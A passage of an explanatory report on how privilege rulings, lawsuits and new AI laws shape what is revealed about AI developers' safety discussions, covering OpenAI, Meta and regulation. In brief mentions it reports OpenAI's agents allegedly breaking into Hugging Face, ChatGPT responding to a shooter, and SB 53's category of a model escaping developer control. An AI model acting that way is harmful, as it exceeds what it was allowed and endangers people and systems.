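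On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege. She ordered it to produce its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion and to let the plaintiffs question those lawyers. She wrote that the communications were "likely probative of willfulness," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Stein set her order aside on February 6, 2026.

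### Waiver found and reversed

Wang reasoned that if every reason for the deletion was privileged, as OpenAI claimed, then non-use was a privileged reason, and OpenAI had waived privilege by disclosing it. Stein replied that the phrase "due to non-use" reveals no legal advice, and that a company cannot waive privilege by disclosing something that was never privileged. OpenAI had argued that non-use prompted its discussions with lawyers but was not a reason for the deletion. This is a strained reading of "due to," but Stein did not rely on it.

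Wang had also found that OpenAI made a "moving target" of its privilege claims. At a hearing in January, Stein said the company's shifting stance was "not a good look," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But he concluded that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers, even if its description of the claim was "inartful." He called the instruction to Trinh improper but did not think it justified taking away the privilege.

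The most important disagreement for future cases was about OpenAI's state of mind. The plaintiffs accused it of willful infringement, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work. Wang reasoned that OpenAI was claiming good faith by denying willfulness, so the plaintiffs should be able to see what its lawyers had told it. Stein held that a defendant can deny willfulness without claiming good faith. Plaintiffs have to prove willfulness, while a defendant that proves it infringed innocently can have its damages cut to $200 per infringement. If neither is proven, the infringement falls between the two categories.

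Wang had offered to preserve the privilege if OpenAI gave up both its good-faith defense and its factual arguments against willfulness. Stein required OpenAI to give up only the good-faith defense. It could still dispute the facts, but it could not, for example, have employees testify that they believed their actions were lawful. OpenAI's lawyers had already told Stein that they were "not presenting a good-faith defense."

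If other courts apply this reasoning to safety cases, the chatbot's developer could deny that it consciously disregarded the danger, and cite its partial fix as evidence, without revealing its lawyers' advice. Jurors would learn what the engineers did but not whether a lawyer had warned against the launch. The company would risk losing the privilege if a manager testified that she had believed the launch was legal.

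The ruling also lets a company give a harmless explanation and then refuse to discuss the conversations that could confirm or disprove it. OpenAI gave something up by promising not to offer any nonprivileged reason for the deletion in the litigation. But a company that only wants to reassure the public could make the same promise and lose very little.

A developer may have good reasons to delete pirated books. Chat GPT Is Eating the World points out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another copyright case, Judge William Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping such books permanently. Wang, by contrast, thought OpenAI's reasons for deleting them could be evidence of willful infringement.

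### What the plaintiffs could still use

OpenAI had recovered copies of both datasets and handed them over, although the plaintiffs said the copies were incomplete. Trinh had identified the people involved in the decision and said when they made it. OpenAI noted that the plaintiffs also knew who had carried out the deletion and the technical steps they used. Stein overturned only the November order, so Wang's October ruling on the Slack messages was unaffected.

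The November order also denied privilege for a document containing internal links to LibGen material. OpenAI did not contest that part, according to *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection*. Stein did not mention the document when he set the order aside.

Disclosing a document to the plaintiffs does not make it public. In the public copy of the plaintiffs' memorandum, redactions hide several details of the LibGen downloads, including the name of the employee responsible. Someone outside the lawsuit studying OpenAI's discussions of model safety would have much less to read than the plaintiffs' lawyers.

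### Advice given after an alleged crime

The OpenAI plaintiffs also argued that the crime-fraud exception applied because OpenAI had deleted the books to cover up piracy. Wang rejected this in November, reasoning that discussions about deleting the books must have taken place after the illegal downloads and so could not have furthered them. Stein agreed that there was no probable cause to believe the discussions furthered a crime and were intended to conceal one. He thought this especially clear because OpenAI had handed over the recovered copies.

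Timing also decided the issue in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors accused Meta of downloading pirated books and distributing them to others. The authors wanted the redacted parts of a document dated June 27, 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, by their own account, Meta had stopped downloading from the pirate library Anna's Archive by then. They did not argue that any crime was still under way or being planned.

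This limit could matter for AI safety because companies often consult lawyers after something has gone wrong. If the chatbot's developer sought advice only after withdrawing the model, the advice could hardly have furthered the launch. An injured user would have a better argument if the developer used legal advice to keep misleading customers while the chatbot was still on sale. The District of Columbia judge who applied the exception to Meta's research messages was considering advice about obscuring liability in lawsuits already under way.

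*Kadrey* also involved a shared record in which lawyers and other employees write entries, a kind of document that AI developers probably produce often. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson found that the record had no single primary purpose and ruled on the entries separately. He let Meta redact its lawyers' entries but not those by David McAneny, who was not a lawyer. McAneny had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW," but Hixson found that he was only implementing a business compliance policy. If the chatbot's developer tracked launches in such a record, the engineer's entry giving the failure rate would be open to discovery, but the lawyer's reply would probably be privileged.

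### How often companies claim too much

Wang's October ruling led OpenAI to start reviewing its other privilege claims. In *Class Plaintiffs' Decision on Seeking Costs*, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nelson (2025), wrote that Wang had found a majority of the claims before her "meritless." Wang had also allowed the plaintiffs to seek their legal costs, but they chose not to for the time being and asked OpenAI to hand over improperly withheld documents faster. OpenAI wanted until early December, and fact discovery was due to close in February. A company that withholds too much may therefore face no immediate penalty beyond having to review its claims.

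Rulings against some of OpenAI's privilege claims don't show that most of its claims were wrong. Suppose OpenAI withheld 10,000 documents, and a judge read 20 and rejected the claims over 12 of them. If the court had picked the 20 at random, the share of bad claims among all 10,000 could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 78%. But plaintiffs tend to challenge the entries that look weakest, such as messages among engineers with no lawyer involved, so OpenAI could have made hundreds of bad claims or only a few dozen.

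Other forms of selection hide bad privilege claims. A company can withdraw its weakest claims when an opponent objects, before a judge can reject them. A vague log entry may also keep opponents from realizing that a document is worth challenging. And plaintiffs concentrate on documents that help their own case. The writers suing OpenAI had reason to fight over messages about book piracy, but little reason to challenge any privilege claims over tests of whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons.

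When a company has to review all its claims again, the review covers documents that no opponent picked out, which avoids some of these problems. Google and Meta each withdrew claims over tens of thousands of documents in the disputes described earlier, which suggests that overclaiming goes well beyond a few careless entries. A rate can't be calculated from these totals without the number of claims each company originally made. Some of the withdrawn claims may also have been valid, since a company may choose to release a harmless document rather than pay lawyers to argue about it.

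The evidence supports an estimate only for documents that a determined opponent chooses and gets a judge to read. More than half of the privilege claims over those documents may fail, as they did in October. The failure rate for unchallenged claims is unknown. A court could estimate it by having a neutral lawyer check a random sample. A sample of 400 documents would usually give an estimate within about five percentage points of the true rate.

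### Prompts to AI tools

Safety staff now also describe problems to AI tools, which may keep what they type. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on records of people's exchanges with AI tools. Both cases involved individuals preparing for litigation, so the rulings apply to safety staff only by analogy.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording conversations between Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Heppner had used Claude to work out possible defenses after learning he was the target of an investigation. He later shared the results with his lawyers, who had not told him to use Claude.

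Rakoff held that the conversations were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others. Heppner could not make the documents privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterward. But Rakoff suggested that the conversations might have been privileged if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, because the tool might then have resembled an expert working for a lawyer, as in *Kovel*. He also denied work-product protection, because the lawyers had not requested the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

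In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected similar material. Sohyon Warner had used ChatGPT to prepare her employment lawsuit without a lawyer. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes Patti's observation that AI programs are "tools, not persons." A party can lose work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and Patti did not think that using ChatGPT amounted to either kind of disclosure.

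The rulings differ over whether work-product protection covers material a party prepares without a lawyer's request. They do not conflict over attorney-client privilege, which Patti did not address, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that other recent civil cases have protected material prepared without a lawyer's request, because Rule 26(b)(3) refers to a "party or its representative." A developer facing a civil suit over its chatbot would therefore have some support for asking a court to follow *Warner*.

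Neither ruling would help the engineer much before the launch. If she gave an AI tool the 31 failed conversations and asked how dangerous they were, she would not be consulting a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. Using a private version of the tool would address Rakoff's concern about confidentiality but not these two problems. Her claim would be stronger if a lawyer who needed the analysis to give legal advice had asked her to run it.

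Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) warns employers that people are often more candid in prompts than in emails. It adds that AI recording tools can produce a full transcript of a meeting that might otherwise be documented only in someone's notes. If the chatbot company had used one at its launch meeting, the injured user's lawyer could have read the whole argument about the five-week fix. The firm advises companies to turn recording off during privileged discussions and to train employees not to type anything they would not want a lawyer to read aloud in a deposition.

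This advice could do more harm to safety work than similar advice about email. An engineer who leaves a worry out of an email can still investigate it herself, but an AI tool cannot help her analyze a failure she is afraid to describe.

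## What lawsuits have revealed about AI developers' safety discussions

Rulings on privilege determine what plaintiffs' lawyers can read. The public sees much less, mostly trial exhibits and court filings that judges have refused to seal. In 2026, evidence of how AI developers discuss safety came out in lawsuits over OpenAI's corporate structure, a school shooting in Canada and Meta's chatbots.

News reports often mix evidence of very different strength. In the chatbot example, the engineer's message would prove what she wrote and when, but not that she was right. If she testified two years later that she had also warned her manager aloud, a jury would have to trust her memory, although lying under oath is a crime and the company's lawyers could cross-examine her. If the injured user claimed in the complaint that the chief executive had ignored the warning, that would be an allegation until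 the user proved it.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers cited careless safety testing as evidence that OpenAI had given up on that mission.

The trial took place in Oakland before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. On May 18, 2026, the jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide who was telling the truth about safety.

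### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

The most specific testimony about a safety review came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a video deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. According to AI Directory, a site that summarizes AI news, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She testified that she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

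Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more serious allegation. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His opinion is not evidence that Altman did this, because he was only judging the facts Molo asked him to assume. Murati testified that the model she was discussing did go through the board. If she meant GPT-4 Turbo, which seems likely, her testimony contradicts part of Molo's allegation.

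Written records could settle part of this dispute. The safety board's files should show whether it reviewed the model, and a dated message from Kwon would show what the legal department thought. But if Altman made the statement aloud, jurors had only people's memories of what he said. Even with a message from Kwon, they could not tell whether Altman had lied or misunderstood his lawyers.

Murati was senior enough to check the claim with the company's top lawyer. A junior employee who hears that "legal has cleared it" may not feel able to ask for the advice in writing. In the chatbot example, a manager could end the argument about the launch by making such a claim, and the minutes might record an approval that no lawyer had given.

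### Other testimony about safety at OpenAI

Several witnesses gave general opinions of OpenAI's leaders. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Altman, who returned as chief executive within days of his firing, testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings."

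Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage led. She testified that the company became more focused on products while she was there, and that it would have difficulty achieving its mission without the kind of work her team did. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people worked on safety there. He joined the board in August 2024, so he was not a director during the events Murati described.

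Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that at an all-staff meeting in February 2018 he objected that Musk's plan to race toward human-level AI was unsafe, and that Musk called him a "jackass." Colleagues later gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The trophy supports his account of the insult, but it does not record what either man said about the risks. Achiam also testified that he had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

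The best-known written exhibits were harder to dispute because they did not depend on memory, but they were not about safety. During his brief removal, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad," and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). Molo also cited Brockman's private journal, in which he mentioned that he could gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company.

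### How evidence spreads to other lawsuits

Once a document comes to light in one lawsuit, plaintiffs in other lawsuits know to ask for it. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce Brockman's journal in the copyright litigation, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The plaintiffs, who are authors and news publishers, had also asked for deposition transcripts from the Musk case and two memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Sutskever had produced the memos in the Musk case, so plaintiffs may be able to get records of a company's history from former employees as well as from the company.

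The earlier model of a written warning was based on a single lawsuit. If several groups of plaintiffs can use the same document, writing it costs the company more than the model predicts. An executive who has read about Brockman's journal also has an obvious reason not to keep one.

Wang's order also shows the limits of testimony. In US litigation, a company may have to choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed topics, and it must prepare that person. Wang found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its witness, Vinnie Monaco, and that his answers and a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. If the chatbot's developer chose a witness who had never spoken to the engineer, that witness could truthfully say he knew of no warning. The user's lawyer would then have to find the engineer or go back to the judge.

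### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's discussions in June 2025 comes from allegations, which Bond (2026) describes in detail in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs in one April 2026 lawsuit allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning." They also allege that the company's investigators read the conversations, decided that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people," and recommended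 telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

Thirty more complaints, filed on September 2, allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and policy. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The phrase means the plaintiffs believe this but do not claim to know it firsthand.

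Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and denied that political or public relations concerns influenced the decision. In the passages Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but does not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. His statement was not sworn testimony either. Altman has apologized to the community for the company's failure to alert the police about the account.

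Both sides could be partly right. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others." An investigator could have thought the threat credible while someone else decided it was not imminent. If OpenAI used the same standard in June 2025, a dated note explaining that judgment might help its defense, but a written recommendation to call the police would be strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. If the staff made the decision on a call, the plaintiffs will have to reconstruct it from the participants' memories.

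### What the December order unsealed

In September, Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). She was announcing the province's own lawsuit against the company in California. A few days earlier, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

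OpenAI and Altman then asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, because they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes her response to each argument:

- OpenAI pointed to the RCMP's investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.
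- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody there had claimed a privacy interest, and the province opposed sealing the logs.
- It relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of people's electronic communications, but failed to show that the act applied to ChatGPT.

Corley also thought a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She granted the plaintiffs' request to redact advice about making weapons and explosives.

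The order covers the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, not OpenAI's internal messages about whether to call the police. It also did not put the complete logs online immediately. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs would file amended complaints with long quotations from the chats on December 8, while the two sides negotiated redactions to the full logs. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) reports that filings made public that day detail what ChatGPT told the shooter, including on the day of the attack.

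Chat logs have an advantage over internal reports as evidence because no manager or lawyer chose their wording. Jurors can read what the shooter typed into her first account and judge whether the investigators should have been alarmed. The logs do not show what the investigators thought or what anyone said in reply.

### Internal messages about Meta's chatbots

The New Mexico case against Meta has produced staff messages about AI safety. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accuses the company of failing to protect children. Internal documents about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play a character, became public on January 26, 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), they show that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions.

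Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024. According to the summary, Zuckerberg believed that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and should let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reproduces a message from the following month in which one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off," but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision."

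The employee's message is good evidence that staff asked for parental controls and that someone refused. It is weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, because the employee was repeating what other managers had said about him. The meeting summary is closer to the source, but it is also a paraphrase. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots. Both accounts could be accurate, because he could have given that instruction and also refused to add parental controls.

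### The suicide cases and the states' lawsuits

According to Bond, by September 2, 2026, families and others had filed more than 30 lawsuits, most of them about ChatGPT, against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. A family with access to a dead relative's account can read the conversations without waiting for discovery. But to learn whether the company knew about a fault, the family needs the staff's messages and test results, and few of those have become public in the suicide cases.

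State governments may have a better chance of getting the documents, since they can usually afford a longer legal fight. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe, including for children. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University. Eight more states sued on October 14 with similar claims, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

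California followed on November 16 with a lawsuit over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. None of the states' cases appears to have reached trial as of early December.

Internal test results are especially important to a claim like Florida's, because the state can compare them with what the company told the public. Plaintiffs in the social media litigation made a similar comparison in a brief. They said Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%. According to The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'*, the plaintiffs said Meta's published research gave only the 3.1%, as an upper bound for problematic use.

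### What the disclosed papers say about candor

AI developers have not completely sanitized their safety records, which contain frank messages. Meta's chatbot staff put their objections in writing and named the person they held responsible. In a message disclosed in the social media cases, a Meta researcher wrote of Instagram, "oh my gosh yall IG is a drug."

It is much harder to judge how common such messages are, because plaintiffs choose which ones to show. Suppose training in careful writing cut the number of frank messages about a risk from 2,000 to 40. A lawyer with time for 20 exhibits could still fill all 20, and the jury would not see the drop. YouTube, like Meta, complained about selection, calling one disclosed slide a "cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework." The complaint is fair, but a company that has the full set of documents can file others to give context.

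Selection can also make a company look better than it was, because plaintiffs cannot show a jury a warning that the company withheld as privileged or that nobody wrote down. A settlement can also keep exhibits from reaching a courtroom.

The dates of the documents give a little more information about whether lawsuits change what people write:

| What someone wrote | Date | Litigation at the time |
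|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's email against telling parents about teenagers' live videos | 2016 | Years before the current lawsuits over teenagers' mental health |
| Altman and Murati's texts | November 2023 | Before Musk sued OpenAI |
| Summary of the meeting on Meta's chatbots | February 2024 | More than a year into the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health |
| Messages about parental controls for the chatbots | March 2024 | The same |

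The 2016 email and the texts don't show how people write once they expect a particular lawsuit. The chatbot documents are more useful because Meta's staff were still writing bluntly about risks to minors when the company already faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. But those lawsuits concerned social media, so people working on chatbots may not have expected plaintiffs to read their messages.

The July 2023 chat about Instagram suggests that legal caution changes formal documents before it changes employees' chats. Meta's lawyers removed figures from slides for executives, while employees discussed the lawyers' reasons in writing. If that pattern is typical, plaintiffs will find more candor in chats than in presentations, provided the company has kept the chats. But this is only one episode, and it involved social media research.

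No similar comparison for OpenAI appears to be public. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could provide one if the plaintiffs obtain the investigators' messages about dangerous accounts from both before and after the shooting. If the later messages were shorter or the later discussions included more lawyers, that would suggest that fear of litigation had changed what the investigators wrote. But OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the shooting, so some of the difference could come from new procedures.

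## What auditors and regulators are allowed to see

Auditors and regulators can sometimes read a developer's files without a lawsuit, so they could check whether a published safety report matches the internal record. But a company that shows them privileged papers may lose the right to withhold those papers from plaintiffs. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to refuse access even when the papers contain nothing that would trouble a regulator.

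### Why showing a regulator can mean showing everyone

Suppose the chatbot developer's lawyers wrote a memo about the missing drug warnings, and a state regulator asks for it. The company hands it over after the regulator promises in writing to keep it confidential. When the injured user later demands the same memo, the company argues that it gave up privilege only toward the regulator. Lawyers call this idea selective waiver, and most US courts reject it.

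The Eighth Circuit accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), after a company had given its lawyers' investigation report to the SEC. The judges feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them. Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider the question has disagreed. In *In re Qwest Communications* (2006), a telephone company had given more than 220,000 pages of protected documents to the Justice Department and the SEC under confidentiality agreements. The Tenth Circuit refused to stop shareholders from getting them too. It pointed out that Qwest had cooperated without any assurance that courts would recognize selective waiver, which weakened the argument that companies won't cooperate without it.

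Since 2006, Congress has allowed banks to give privileged material to their supervisors and still withhold it from everyone else. No such statute covers AI developers. If one did, a company could show a regulator the memo about the drug warnings and still withhold it from the injured user. She would be no worse off if the company would otherwise have kept the memo from everyone. But if it would have cooperated with the regulator anyway, as Qwest did, she would lose a chance to obtain the memo.

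Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege because it depends on keeping the material from opponents rather than from everyone. A regulator investigating the company usually counts as an opponent, but an auditor may not.

### What companies show their financial auditors

Companies have argued for decades about what financial auditors may see, and those disputes are the closest comparison for AI safety audits. Many concern tax. A listed company has to set money aside for taxes it might owe if the authorities challenge its returns. To check the amount, the auditor needs to know which of the company's tax positions are weak, information the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also wants.

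In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the IRS demanded the accounting firm's papers analyzing the tax reserves of Amerada Hess, an oil company. An appeals court had created a new protection for such papers because it feared that companies would stop being frank with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. The justices reasoned that an auditor who certifies a company's accounts is a "public watchdog" with duties to investors and cannot also be the company's confidential adviser. They doubted that companies would become less frank, because an auditor who can't get the information can refuse to give the company a clean opinion.

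*United States v. Textron* (2009) concerned spreadsheets in which Textron listed its disputable tax positions and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of losing each one in court. Textron had shown them to its auditor. The First Circuit ruled three to two that the spreadsheets were not work product, because Textron had prepared them to support its financial statements and not for use in a lawsuit. The dissenters thought work-product protection was meant for exactly this kind of estimate.

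The D.C. Circuit ruled more favorably for companies in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010). Dow Chemical had shown its auditor, Deloitte, documents about a tax dispute. The court held that this did not waive work-product protection, because Deloitte was not Dow's opponent and had a duty to keep the documents confidential.

Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose. In 1997 the First Circuit held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could no longer withhold its lawyers' bills and some committee minutes from the IRS because it had given them to the Defense Department's contract auditors. Lawyers and accountants had agreed on a compromise in the 1970s, partly to avoid losing privilege this way. Under it, the auditor writes to the company's lawyers about pending lawsuits, and the lawyers reply in guarded terms, usually predicting a result only when a win or a loss is close to certain.

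An AI safety auditor could read the colleague's report on the 500 test conversations without endangering any privilege, because none applies to it. The company would probably refuse to show the memo on liability, but a guarded letter from its lawyers might be an adequate substitute. The results of red teaming run by lawyers are harder to share. If the company expected a lawsuit when it ordered the tests, it could cite *Deloitte* and show the results to an auditor who promised confidentiality. But many AI evaluators exist to publish their findings, and a court might decide that an evaluator with a right to publish could pass the results to the company's opponents.

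A financial auditor also has more power over the company than an outside AI evaluator has over a developer. Listed companies can hardly do without a clean audit opinion, but an AI developer can usually release a model even if the evaluator was dissatisfied with the access it got.

### What the new AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new advanced model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the harm comes about in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. A missing drug warning doesn't meet this definition, even if it harms hundreds of users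 one at a time.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The statute also allows redactions to protect public safety or comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Privilege isn't a listed ground for redaction, but a developer hardly needs it to be, because it writes the document itself and can leave its lawyers' findings out of every draft. The unredacted version would then omit those findings too.

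New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterward. Amendments then rewrote most of the act to resemble California's law. The original requirement went further than California's, which makes developers keep the text they cut from a published document but not the raw tests behind it.

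From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act and explain each deviation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to Latham & Watkins. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the developer may impose reasonable security rules on this access but may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. California's legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer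 Protection Committee.

An Illinois auditor who asks for a lawyer's memo may not get it, because courts do not usually read a general power to demand documents as abolishing privilege. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court let the company withhold questionnaires from the tax authorities, even though they had a broad statutory power to demand papers. The auditor could report that the refusal had limited the audit, but would first have to know that the memo existed.

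The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and model reports, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Officials therefore see a fuller record than the public, which gets summaries at most.

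### Penalties for false statements and the appeal of vague ones

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025), and a violation can cost up to $1 million. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer might test whether a model will help someone make a dangerous virus and get usable help in 9 of 200 attempts. It could publish that figure, but outside researchers might later show that better prompts would have worked in 60. Or it could write that the model "may offer limited assistance in some settings," which would be hard to prove false. A penalty for false statements makes the vague wording safer for the company. The good-faith exception makes publishing the figure less risky, but the company might have to open its internal records to show that it had been reasonable.

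Some vague statements can violate the ban on misleading statements. In a 2021 securities case, which did not concern AI safety, the Ninth Circuit considered what Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors after Google's staff found a privacy bug in its social network. Alphabet had reported no material change in its risks, although an internal memo had warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. The court let the shareholders' claims proceed because a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical once it has come true. By that reasoning, the chatbot developer's note that reliability "may vary in extended conversations" seems legally questionable, because the company had already counted 31 failures. But Alphabet's shareholders could cite a memo, and the chatbot developer's note would be much harder to challenge if nobody at the company had written down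 the count.

A company can also disclose less. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that pure silence does not violate the main federal rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. The AI laws limit that option by requiring some disclosures, but these need not always be detailed. A developer could write California's required notice of a serious incident in a few careful sentences, since Mayer Brown lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

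The EU's AI Act deals with vagueness more directly. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. If officials asked for the figure of 9 in 200 and a company omitted it, the answer would be incomplete even if every word was true. This seems a better incentive than a ban on falsehood alone, but it works only if officials know what to ask. All these laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether developers' reports have become more accurate or only more cautious.

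### In-house lawyers and the European Commission

The Commission may also be able to read legal advice that a US court would protect. In 2003 its officials searched the British premises of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals company, and its subsidiary Akcros for evidence of a cartel. They copied two emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house Akzo lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover the emails. The court reasoned that a lawyer who depends on an employer for a salary cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer, even if bound by the bar's ethical rules.

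In Commission investigations, privilege therefore covers only advice from independent lawyers, who under an earlier ruling must also be qualified in Europe. *Akzo Nobel* was a competition case, and no court appears to have applied it to the AI Act. But the Commission enforces that act against developers of general-purpose AI, and the judges' reasoning about salaried lawyers would apply equally there.

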